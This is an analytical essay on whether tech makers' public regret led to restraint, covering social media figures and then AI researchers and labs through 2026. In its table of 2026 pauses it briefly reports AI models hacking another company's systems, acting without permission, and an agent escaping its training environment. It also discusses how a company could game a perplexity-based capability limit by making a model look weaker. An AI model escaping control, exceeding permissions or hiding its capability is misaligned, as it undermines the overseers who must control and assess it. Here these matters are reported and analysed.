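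The list also has no comparison group of people who voiced no regret. Lewis did speak to two Apple engineers, Justin Santamaria and Chris Marcellino, who helped develop push notifications and seemed to feel no guilt about it. Santamaria went on to run a startup, while Marcellino left the San Francisco area and retrained as a neurosurgeon. One of the two gave up building technology, which is a higher proportion than among those who voiced regret. Two people are too few to support a conclusion, but without a comparison group we can't tell whether people who voiced regret were more likely to stop.

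All eleven were also outside the company concerned when they spoke publicly, so their remorse could at most predict what they did later in their careers.

### Giving up the product instead of the work

Several of these makers did show restraint, but in how they used technology themselves. Rosenstein banned himself from Snapchat and had his assistant set up parental controls on his new phone to stop him from downloading apps. Pearlman hired someone to look after her Facebook page. Brichter, who designed the gesture of pulling down a screen to refresh it, leaves his phone charging in the kitchen at seven in the evening and doesn't touch it until morning. He told Lewis that he had spent years wondering whether anything he had made was good for society.

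Limiting one's own use doesn't count as restraint here, since it leaves the product unchanged for everyone else. It also doesn't require remorse. Nir Eyal, a consultant who taught companies how to make their products habit-forming, told an audience in 2017 that he had installed a timer to cut off his family's internet every day. In the same talk he defended his trade, comparing technology companies to bakers, who he said shouldn't be blamed for making delicious cakes.

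Raskin, who designed the infinite scroll in 2006, did more. The infinite scroll keeps loading new material so that the reader never reaches the bottom of a page. By Shaked's account, he later calculated that it wastes 200,000 human lifetimes a day. That figure cannot be right, because an 80-year life lasts about 700,000 hours, so 200,000 of them would come to 140 billion hours, or more than 17 hours a day for every person on Earth. His guilt led him to propose rules for inventors. One would require a company to apply for a new licence whenever its users reached a milestone, such as a million or a billion, and to account for the good and harm done so far. He also set up a "doubt club", where entrepreneurs who are not competitors can discuss their misgivings in confidence. Both ideas would raise doubts earlier, while the maker could still act on them.

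### Harris: a promotion, then a campaign

In February 2013 Harris sent ten close colleagues a 141-slide presentation called *A Call to Minimize Distraction & Respect Users' Attention*. In it he wrote that Google, Apple and Facebook should "feel an enormous responsibility" for how much of their lives people spent on their phones. Lewis reports that the slides reached some 5,000 employees, while the biographical article *Tristan Harris* puts the eventual number in the tens of thousands.

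Google responded by making him its design ethicist. He had time to study how other companies held people's attention, for example by playing the next video automatically or rewarding teenagers for messaging each other every day. But he had no team and no authority over products. "I didn't have a social support structure at all," he told Lewis. The title gave a popular critic a reason to stay, whether or not his managers intended it to.

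Harris left Google in December 2015 to co-found Time Well Spent, a campaigning group that became the Center for Humane Technology. According to the podcast The Gray Area, he left because Google's business model depended on taking up more of people's time. He gave up a good salary, though much less than Acton lost, and became far better known as a critic than he had been as a product manager.

Harris's campaign may have changed some products. Voices of VR's *Ethical Design of Humane Technology with Tristan Harris* credits it with the tools on iPhones and Android phones that help people use them more mindfully. Apple and Google announced such tools in 2018. But that January, two investors who together held about $2 billion of Apple's shares had also publicly asked the company to help parents limit children's phone use. Apple makes most of its money from selling devices, so it loses little if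 their owners scroll less. Facebook, which would lose more, adopted Harris's slogan in January 2018, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised that time on Facebook would be "time well spent".

### Acton: $850 million

Brian Acton and Jan Koum sold their messaging service, WhatsApp, to Facebook in 2014 in a deal worth about $22 billion when it closed. They disliked advertising and had planned to charge each user a dollar a year. Acton later said that a billion users would have brought in a billion dollars a year, but that Facebook wanted "multibillions".

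WhatsApp co-founder Brian Acton resigned in September 2017 over Facebook's plans to make money from WhatsApp. According to Fox Business' *WhatsApp co-founder calls himself 'sellout' for $22B Facebook deal*, leaving cost him about $850 million in stock that he would have received only by staying longer. Acton told Forbes that he had first tried to keep the stock by invoking a clause in his contract that released all his shares if Facebook introduced such plans without his consent. Facebook's lawyers disagreed, and he left without the stock.

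Six months later he called on people to delete Facebook, though he had already made an enormous fortune from the sale (Meyer, 2018, *WhatsApp Co-Founder, Who Made Billions from Facebook, Says It's Time to #DeleteFacebook*). He did not express remorse until September 2018, a year after resigning. "I sold my users' privacy to a larger benefit," he told Forbes, and "I am a sellout."

Even so, Acton gave up more than anyone else in the table. An executive who only wanted to look principled could have waited for the shares and then given the same interview. Acton also put $50 million into Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and helped set up the nonprofit foundation that runs it, as VentureBeat reported in *WhatsApp cofounder Brian Acton calls himself a sellout for taking Facebook's cash* (2018).

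Despite his remorse, Acton defended the sale of WhatsApp to Facebook. *WhatsApp Co-Founder Brian Acton Repeats Call to Delete Facebook* (Sherman, 2019) describes a talk to Stanford students in which he said that he had to think of his 50 employees and his investors, and that as a minority shareholder he "didn't have the full clout to say no". Koum left Facebook in 2018, reportedly over its plans for users' data. If that report is right, he took much the same step as Acton without voicing comparable remorse.

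Acton had more success building an alternative to WhatsApp than changing the product he regretted. His resignation did not keep advertising out of the app for good, as Meta (formerly Facebook) began showing adverts there in 2025.

### Palihapitiya: two days

Chamath Palihapitiya worked at Facebook from 2007 to 2011 and helped it add 650 million users. In early November 2017 he told an audience at Stanford's business school that he felt "tremendous guilt" about tools that were destroying how society works. In Stanford's account of the talk, Snyder (2017) quotes him as saying, "My solution is I just don't use these tools anymore." He also urged the students to "get the money" and keep their moral compass.

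His remarks spread widely about a month later. Facebook said he had not worked there for more than six years and that it was now a very different company. Executives privately told him they were disappointed and encouraged him to learn about their recent efforts, according to a Bloomberg and Washington Post report that Dawn republished. Two days after Facebook's statement, he wrote that Facebook was "a force for good in the world" and a company he loved.

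He also changed his account of what the builders had known. Business Insider's *Former Facebook exec* quotes both versions. At Stanford he had said that "we kind of knew something bad could happen", but in the later post he wrote that people had abused social media "in ways that we, their architects, never imagined". The first version describes an engineer who suspected the danger and carried on. The second describes someone closer to Williams's blameless lorry driver, which let him keep using the language of guilt while withdrawing most of the reason for it.

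Palihapitiya was rich, had left Facebook long before and needed nothing obvious from it, yet he retreated under social pressure. His statement did lead Facebook to publish a long post that same week, "Is social media bad for us?", with one of its fullest admissions yet that using social media could be harmful. Facebook conceded that scrolling passively was not associated with greater well-being. According to Business Insider's *Facebook responds to former exec who feels 'tremendous guilt'*, the company also said it was willing to reduce its profits to make the right investments. Roger McNamee, an early investor who had become a critic, saw no broader change.

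### Did hiding the likes help?

Rosenstein stayed up all night in 2007 to write a prototype of the like button, and ten years later called likes "bright dings of pseudo-pleasure". In 2019 Instagram, which Facebook owned, began a test in which users could see the number of likes on their own posts but not on other people's. The test started in Canada, expanded to six more countries in July and reached the United States in November.

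In October 2021 The New York Times reported, based on internal documents that Haugen had copied, that when Instagram hid like counts, people interacted less with posts and adverts, but teenagers were no less socially anxious. Young users also didn't share more photographs, as the company had hoped they would. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said that some people liked the change and others didn't. In May 2021 Instagram and Facebook made hiding the counts optional and left them visible by default.

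There is no sign that Rosenstein's regret led to the experiment, which Mosseri described as an attempt to make Instagram feel less like a competition. The results also suggest that regretting a product is a poor guide to fixing it. Rosenstein, who built the button, was well placed to describe its pull, but removing the like counts did not relieve the anxiety that many people blamed on them.

In 2019 Wetherell told BuzzFeed News that building the retweet button was like handing a loaded weapon to four-year-olds. Twitter changed the feature before the American election of 2020, prompting people to add a comment before passing on a post, in the hope that they would think first. Sharing fell by about 20%, but many of the extra comments were a single word, and Twitter dropped the prompt that December. Twitter made the change to slow misinformation during the election, and again nothing suggests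 that Wetherell's regret was the reason.

Among these eleven, there is no clear case of a company changing a feature because its maker was sorry. Rosenstein, Brichter and Wetherell no longer controlled what they had made, whereas Nguyen still controlled Flappy Bird.

### What disclosures and lawsuits changed

Leaked documents brought results faster than the makers' expressions of regret did. In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories based on Haugen's files, and within two weeks Facebook paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children. A group of state attorneys general announced an investigation that November, and many states sued in 2023. Since December 2025 an Australian law has required the main platforms to keep people under 16 from holding accounts.

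American courts ruled on the features themselves in 2026. In March a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google were negligent in designing features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and awarded $6 million, according to Scientific American (2026). Both companies appealed. In August a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million and to limit teenagers' use for five years, The Irish Times reported in *Meta ordered to pay $567 million over harm to children’s wellbeing* (2026). Meta said it would appeal that ruling too.

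The states' main case went to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August. Eight days later Meta settled, without admitting wrongdoing. Mosseri had testified the day before and denied hiding safety information from the public, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). A judge approved the deal the same day. These are some of the terms for users under 18:

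| Feature | Change |
|---|---|
| Time on Facebook and Instagram | Two hours a day in total, unless a parent lifts the limit |
| Night-time use | Blocked from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent allows it |
| Like counts | Hidden |
| Autoplay | Teenagers can turn it off |
| Personalized feed | Teenagers can choose one without personalization |

Meta (2026) describes the hidden like counts as a default, while the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) calls the same term a ban. Either way, teenagers no longer have to choose to hide like counts, an option Meta introduced in 2021. If the earlier tests are a guide, hiding the counts will help them less than the time limits will.

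Meta put the cost of the settlement at about $18 billion over ten years, including a separate agreement with Texas, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). About 30% of that is payable only if TikTok and YouTube adopt similar limits and make matching payments. The guaranteed part is roughly $1.3 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's revenue. Meta had said it faced theoretical penalties of $1.4 trillion if it lost, so it had a strong reason to settle whatever its executives felt.

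Meta defended the condition with a version of the replacement argument, saying that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. This is probably true of some teenagers. The states did not accept it as a reason to do nothing, and the deal with Meta gives them stricter limits if its competitors join.

Critics think the settlement doesn't address the main problem. Kopp (2026), in *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine*, argues that Meta's advertising business is designed to work by capturing young people's attention. The most addictive features may also be ones that people want. Larry Magid, an online-safety campaigner who advises Meta, told Sataua (2026), in *Instagram is like a digital cigarette and box of chocolates*, that he had switched his own Facebook feed to chronological order, found it boring and switched back. Many teenagers will probably switch back from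 the non-personalized feed too.

### Executives who apologized and stayed

Unlike the eleven, Zuckerberg voiced regret while he still controlled the product. In September 2017, at the end of Yom Kippur, the Jewish day of atonement, he asked forgiveness for the ways people had used his work to divide others. Four months later Facebook changed its news feed to favour posts from friends and family. He said the company had already reduced the time people spent on the site by about 50 million hours a day, mainly by showing fewer viral videos.

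That looks like restraint following remorse, and it did reduce use at first. But the documents Haugen copied show that staff had been worried about people commenting and sharing less, and the new system gave extra weight to posts that provoked comments. Facebook's researchers later warned that the system was rewarding outrage. According to The Wall Street Journal, Zuckerberg resisted some of their proposed fixes because he feared that people would interact less.

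Mark Zuckerberg's best-known apology came on 31 January 2024, at a Senate hearing on the sexual exploitation of children online. Senator Josh Hawley asked whether he would apologize to the families attending, many of whom held photographs of children who had died or been harmed. Zuckerberg stood and turned to tell them, "I'm sorry for everything you have all been through." He expressed sympathy without accepting that Meta had caused their suffering, then described the company's investment in safety.

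That September Meta introduced Teen Accounts, which made young people's Instagram profiles private by default and restricted who could message them. The apology may have contributed to the change, but the states had sued the company the year before and Congress was debating a children's safety bill, so Meta had other reasons to act. In the same month Zuckerberg told a podcast audience in San Francisco that he had been wrong to accept blame for problems he didn't think Facebook had caused, calling this a "20-year mistake". In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful speech.

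Evan Spiegel, the head of Snap, also apologized at the Senate hearing, to parents whose children had died after buying drugs through Snapchat. Snap had endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act a few days earlier, but Meta had not. The endorsement was only policy advocacy, but it committed Snap to a particular rule that others could hold it to, whereas Zuckerberg's apology committed Meta to nothing that anyone could check.

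Lewis observes that founders and chief executives rarely join the critics, and that most of those who expressed regret had worked one or two levels below them. Judging by the Californian survey, developers still at social media firms were not eager to refuse harmful work either.

### The prodigal tech bro

In *The Prodigal Techbro* (The Conversationalist, March 2020), Maria Farrell, a writer on technology and digital rights, argued that former technology executives are celebrated for their change of heart without first being disgraced. The title refers to the biblical parable of a son who wastes his inheritance, returns in disgrace and is given a feast. According to Farrell, the executives realize that their old employers are harmful, then get book deals, funding and invitations to speak as experts on how to rein in those companies.

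Farrell named Harris and McNamee, wished both well, and said she was glad that McNamee had testified to Congress. But she objected that they crowd out people like Nighat Dad, who had defended women and dissidents online in Pakistan, and Gus Hosein, who had worked on privacy for over 20 years. Neither had first taken a technology company's money. Farrell thought that focusing on insiders also narrows the choice of remedies, because they tend to want better-run companies and modest rules. In *Story ate the world. I'm biting back* (2020), she made the same criticism of *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary that prominently features Harris.

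Other writers agree that the harms were visible early. In *The tech bro whitewash*, the developer Ben Werdmuller welcomes the film's warnings but recalls that he and others understood the dangers of platforms like Facebook when they were new. OneZero's *To Understand Facebook Today, Read Its Earliest Critics* also disputes that everyone used to admire the company.

Farrell's most important point here is that people have less reason to refuse the work at the start if they can take the salary and shares for ten years, then build a second career on regret. Public remorse also becomes weaker evidence of conscience, since people may be paid for it. This argument fits the makers who offered only their own story better than it fits Acton, who lost far more than he could earn back from a speaking career. It is also hard to test, because nobody knows how many young engineers take such a job expecting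 to repent later.

Insiders can supply evidence nobody else has. Digital rights groups had criticized Facebook for years, but they could not see its internal research. Haugen copied tens of thousands of pages, including a slide with the finding that Instagram made body image worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook objected that the figure covered only girls who already worried about their body image, but outsiders could not have debated the finding without the slide. She took a legal risk in copying the files, although whistleblower law gave her some protection.

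Courts can obtain such documents even if no one expresses regret. EPIC, an American privacy group, notes that the states relied heavily on internal research and messages that Meta had to hand over in the lawsuit. But the states opened their investigation only after Haugen's disclosures, so she probably hastened the lawsuit.

Béjar ran safety engineering at Facebook until 2015 and returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram, partly because his teenage daughter was receiving unwanted sexual advances there. His team surveyed users about what had happened to them in the previous seven days, and about one in eight of those aged 13 to 15 reported an unwanted sexual advance. On 5 October 2021, the day Haugen testified to the Senate, he sent the findings to Zuckerberg and other executives. He thought they did too little in response, and two years later he gave the figures to the Senate.

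## Have AI scientists who voiced regret changed their work?

Most makers of social media no longer controlled their products when they voiced regret, but leading AI scientists have more often spoken while they could still choose what to work on next. Joseph Redmon, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio each changed their work. The founders of the largest AI companies have described far greater dangers than Redmon did, but most have kept building AI.

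### Redmon stops

As a graduate student at the University of Washington, Redmon created YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a program that finds and labels the objects in an image quickly enough to work on live video. He gave the code away, so anyone could use it, for a wildlife survey or a military drone. In a 2018 paper on the third version, he asked what people would do with such programs. He noted sarcastically how much of the research was done at Google and Facebook or funded by the military, and disclosed in a footnote that Google and the US Navy's research office paid for his own.

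In February 2020 Redmon wrote on Twitter that he had stopped research on computer vision, the field that teaches computers to interpret images, "because I saw the impact my work was having". He said he had loved the work but could no longer ignore its military uses and the threat to privacy. He named his own work, the harm and what he had given up, so his statement is unusually easy to check. The 2018 paper shows that his doubts came before his decision.

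Redmon's refusal changed his own life much more than it changed the technology. Alexey Bochkovskiy and two colleagues published a faster and more accurate YOLO two months after Redmon's announcement, and other developers have released many versions since.

He later returned to computer vision research, and in November 2025 he was listed as a co-author of OlmoEarth, a model from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle that analyses satellite images for environmental work. This was the kind of vision research he had always approved of. In 2018 he had hoped that people would use his detectors for things like counting zebras in a national park. He now fits "changed research direction" better than "refusal or resignation".

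### Hinton leaves Google

Hinton's research on neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units, underlies most of today's AI. He joined Google in 2013, when it bought his small company, and resigned in May 2023 at 75. He told The New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't.

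Hinton's departure from Google was restraint, but it was also partly retirement, so he gave up less than the headlines implied. He said he left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, which he thought had acted responsibly. He also told MIT Technology Review that he was getting too old for detailed technical work.

In October 2024, after winning a share of the Nobel Prize in Physics, Geoffrey Hinton distinguished guilt at having done something you knew you shouldn't from regret over something you would do again in the same circumstances but which may turn out badly. He said he had the second kind of regret. Like Williams's lorry driver, he regrets an outcome without thinking that he acted wrongly, so the best-known regretful scientist in AI has not expressed remorse in the strict sense.

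Since resigning, Hinton has mostly been an advocate. He supported a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. In 2025 he signed Not For Private Gain, an open letter defending the nonprofit's control of OpenAI's business. He also signed a statement that year calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. In January 2026 he told the BBC he was "very sad" that people were not taking the dangers seriously enough.

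### Bengio changes his research

Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yann LeCun. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 convinced him that AI might match human abilities much sooner than he had thought. In May 2023 he told the BBC that he felt "lost" over his life's work and that he would have put safety ahead of usefulness if he had known how fast the field would move.

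He then turned his own research towards safety. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit with about $30 million from donors, and gave up the scientific directorship of Mila, the Montreal research institute he had founded. LawZero is trying to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. Such a system could estimate the chance that another AI's next action will cause harm, and block the action if that chance is too high. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition appeared in February 2026. In January 2026 he told Fortune that his new research had made him much more optimistic.

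Bengio is still building AI, and someone could make a very good predictor much less safe by attaching it to a program that chooses actions. But he has narrowed what he builds and kept to that change for more than three years. Changing direction was easier for him than for most, since he had a secure professorship and no employer whose products depended on his old research.

### Colleagues without regrets

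LeCun, who shared the prize, thinks the danger is exaggerated. According to To Vima, he has compared the intelligence of today's systems to a cat's and argued that those based on large language models will never rival human beings. He was Meta's chief AI scientist for years and left in late 2025 to start a company that would build AI on a different design.

The two prizewinners who voiced unease changed their work to reduce the danger, while the third, who voiced none, carried on with his. Three people are too few to show that voiced unease predicts restraint, but they suggest why it might. LeCun differs from the other two in what he expects AI to do, and there is no reason to think he cares less about the consequences. If he came to share their forecast, he might act as they have. A researcher who counted every resignation from a technology company as restraint would wrongly group LeCun,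 who left Meta, with Hinton.

Redmon's supervisor, Ali Farhadi, also worked on YOLO but voiced no similar regret in public. He co-founded an image-recognition software company that Apple bought in 2020. Five years later, he was running the Allen Institute when it released OlmoEarth, so he and Redmon were working on the same project.

### What the letters of 2023 asked for

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, among them Bengio, Elon Musk and Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI.

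Two MIT students, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, contacted the first hundred signers and interviewed those who were willing. In *Why They're Worried* (2023), they found that relatively few expected AI to threaten humanity's survival soon. Many were more worried about how fast OpenAI, Microsoft and Google were competing. Many also doubted that a pause would happen or achieve much, and had signed to raise the alarm. These people were advocating a policy, not making a promise about their own work, so continuing that work did not make them hypocrites.

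Musk did not break the letter's terms, though he looks like a hypocrite. He had registered his own AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter, but its first model, Grok, released that November, was weaker than GPT-4. Like many physicists who vowed to refuse missile-defence money, he had promised to give up something he did not yet have. Only a handful of laboratories could have trained anything stronger than GPT-4 in those six months, and none of them announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he criticized the letter and did not present this as a response to it.

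That May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who ran three of the leading AI laboratories. The statement contained no call to stop any work, so nothing the signatories did later could violate it.

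Mark Zuckerberg, whose company was also building large models, did not sign. He and the three who signed all kept building over the next two years. The rate of restraint was zero in both groups, so the lift is undefined. Signing in 2023 showed what the head of an AI company believed about the technology, but gave almost no indication of what the company would do.

Amodei has since given a reason for not pausing then. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The argument is serious, but it also excuses what his company did.

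### Companies founded out of fear

Worry about AI has repeatedly led people to start AI companies. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) recounts that fear of AI escaping human control led to OpenAI's creation in 2015. Its founders, including Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, thought a nonprofit could be trusted to build AI more than Google could. Amodei and several colleagues later left OpenAI, partly over safety, and founded Anthropic in 2021.

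In November 2023, as a member of OpenAI's board, Sutskever voted to remove Altman, then wrote days later that he deeply regretted taking part. Like James Watson, who came to regret signing the DNA moratorium, he regretted an attempt at restraint. He left in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which said it would "advance capabilities as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. He was still pursuing superintelligence, but the company planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe one.

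Most of the people who resigned in these cases went on doing the same kind of work, and each departure added a competitor to the industry. So founding Anthropic or xAI does not count as restraint, regardless of any good either company has done since.

Not For Private Gain quotes an early statement by OpenAI co-founder Brockman that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build" artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people across most tasks. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful rival came close to building it first, OpenAI would stop competing with that rival and help it. OpenAI has not announced any such step. The Decoder reported that by May 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were justifying the development of superintelligence despite its risks. They argued that it would be very hard to stop because it was getting cheaper to build and more groups were trying.

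### The pauses of 2026

For about three years, the founders' fears led mainly to speeches and policy proposals, and these continued in 2026. That June, Anthropic said it would be good to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, while OpenAI argued that governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Days later, Amodei called for mandatory testing. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would call the proposal either a way to lock in Anthropic's dominance or a marketing ploy.

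But the companies also began to hold back some of their own work.

| When, in 2026 | Company | What it held back | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | General release of its Mythos-class models | Fear that people would use them for cyberattacks |
| August | OpenAI | Some training, for two weeks | Its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face |
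| Summer | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models, for several weeks | Two incidents in which its models acted without permission |
| September | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | An AI agent had escaped from its training environment |
| Announced in November | Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model, for at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

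Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described OpenAI and Anthropic as the first leading laboratories to reveal such pauses. The pauses are weak evidence that signing the extinction statement predicted restraint. The chief executives of both companies had signed it, but so had Hassabis, and Google DeepMind had announced no pause by then. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had also just caused embarrassing incidents, and an executive with no moral unease might have stopped training for a few weeks to find out what had gone wrong.

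The last delay is better evidence, because nothing forced Anthropic to make it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Anthropic also said that after training any model that advances the state of the art, it would wait 14 days before using it in research to improve later models. The wait is short, and Anthropic calls it experimental.

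### Altman and Brockman propose limits

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, but a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before exceeding each one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. Altman and Brockman added that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender that control.

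Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or explain what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Until it does, OpenAI gives up very little by making the promise.

The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word. If *p*₁ is the probability it gave to the first word that actually appeared, *p*₂ to the second, and so on for *N* words, then

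loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*, with *n* = *N*

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave each correct word a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested the measure the week before and published the company's own figures. This did involve a sacrifice, because it gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", as Pachocki acknowledged (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The figures were also alarming. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen about seven times as fast.

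Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss describes a model after the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. It does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model learns to solve problems by trial and error.

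*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability. A limit based on loss alone would have treated them the same. Such a limit could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which both OpenAI and Anthropic had named that summer as a source of their models' misbehaviour.

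A company could also cheat to get around a limit on pre-training perplexity. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter "Z". Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. They still think a limit would be better than none, as one measure among several.

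So far, both sides' statements are policy advocacy. But OpenAI and its rival Anthropic have each disclosed information they normally guard, Anthropic within two weeks of OpenAI. If they agree on a number and one of them then stops short of it, that company will have shown restraint.

### Would someone else have done it?

Whether Hinton's "normal excuse" holds for someone depends on how hard that person is to replace and whether delaying the work does any good.

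Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project to build a dangerous AI system needs 144 units of work. Nine team members each do one unit a month, and one exceptional researcher does three, so the team finishes in 12 months. Meanwhile, safety researchers are learning how to control the system, and each extra month they get lowers the chance of a disaster by half a percentage point.

| Who leaves at the start | Finishing time | Delay | Fall in risk |
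|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary member, replaced after a month | 12.1 months | 0.1 months | 0.04 points |
| An ordinary member, never replaced | 13.1 months | 1.1 months | 0.5 points |
| The exceptional researcher, replaced at once by an ordinary one | 14.4 months | 2.4 months | 1.2 points |

The exceptional researcher's departure reduces the risk nearly 30 times as much as the departure of the ordinary member who is soon replaced. But if a rival company will finish an equally dangerous system after 12.5 months, no departure can delay the first such system by more than half a month, so the risk falls by at most a quarter of a point. If the exceptional researcher joins the rival, she may bring the date forward. The risk does not fall at all if nobody uses the extra time to improve safety.

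Redmon was easy to replace, since others had his code and improved it within weeks. Today's leading researchers appear much harder to replace. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some of them more than $100 million, which no company would pay for someone it could replace in a month. The argument that someone else would do the work anyway is therefore weakest for the researchers whose views on AI get the most attention.

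The best defence of this argument is that leading companies reach similar results within months of one another. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, notes that Anthropic itself said in October that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. One resignation might therefore delay the technology by only days.

The claim that delay has no value is harder to defend in 2026 than it was in 2023. Amodei now thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, because current models give researchers so much to study. He wants companies and governments to work together to create that delay, since no individual could. But if an extra year is that valuable, a delay of a few weeks also has some value.

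The replacement argument also covers only a person's labour. Google could easily do without Hinton's technical work, but resigning gave him a public platform he would not have had as an employee. A successor could not have spoken with the authority of having invented the technology.

### Should careful builders lead?

The replacement argument is that continuing the work does no harm, but Amodei makes the bolder claim that it does good. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the risk from AI depends on how people build it. Since many groups can build it, he thinks a careful company should show that responsible methods are compatible with success, and so put pressure on the others to adopt them. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

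He gives an example from recruitment. When candidates tell him they chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done this, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He also admits that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

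In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic draws its competitors into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race towards safety. He considers Anthropic's standards so low that persuading others to meet them would not be worth the acceleration. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) is less sure whether it can be right to build something so dangerous because you would do it more safely than others. But he argues that anyone who takes on the task has a greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

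The disagreement depends partly on whether a careful company holds back when its rivals don't. If it never does, its good intentions make little difference to the speed of the race. Anthropic has held back at least twice, by delaying the general release of Mythos and by postponing the training of its next model. Amodei said the first decision probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He called the second, a six-week delay, very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

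Anthropic has removed its earlier commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026), who worked on AI research at Anthropic until the summer of 2026, cites this as an example of safety policies giving way to competition. He credits the company with real sacrifices but was troubled by how much it took to justify any decision that risked falling behind. Amodei still says the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but without stated conditions, it is harder to hold the company to that promise.

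Max Tegmark, who heads the institute behind the 2023 pause letter, blames the companies for the race. He says it might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*. Anthropic can reply that it supported some laws, including California's. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei may be sincere but notes that he was calling for a slowdown while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that preserved the companies' current positions would benefit the leader.

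Outsiders cannot easily check how careful an AI developer is. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, got unusual access to Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

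A company can also hold back only for as long as its lead lasts. If it pauses longer, a less careful rival overtakes it, and by its own argument it should not let that happen. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to spend on safety when it matters most. If so, the careful-builder argument can justify delays of a few weeks, but longer delays need an agreement with competitors.

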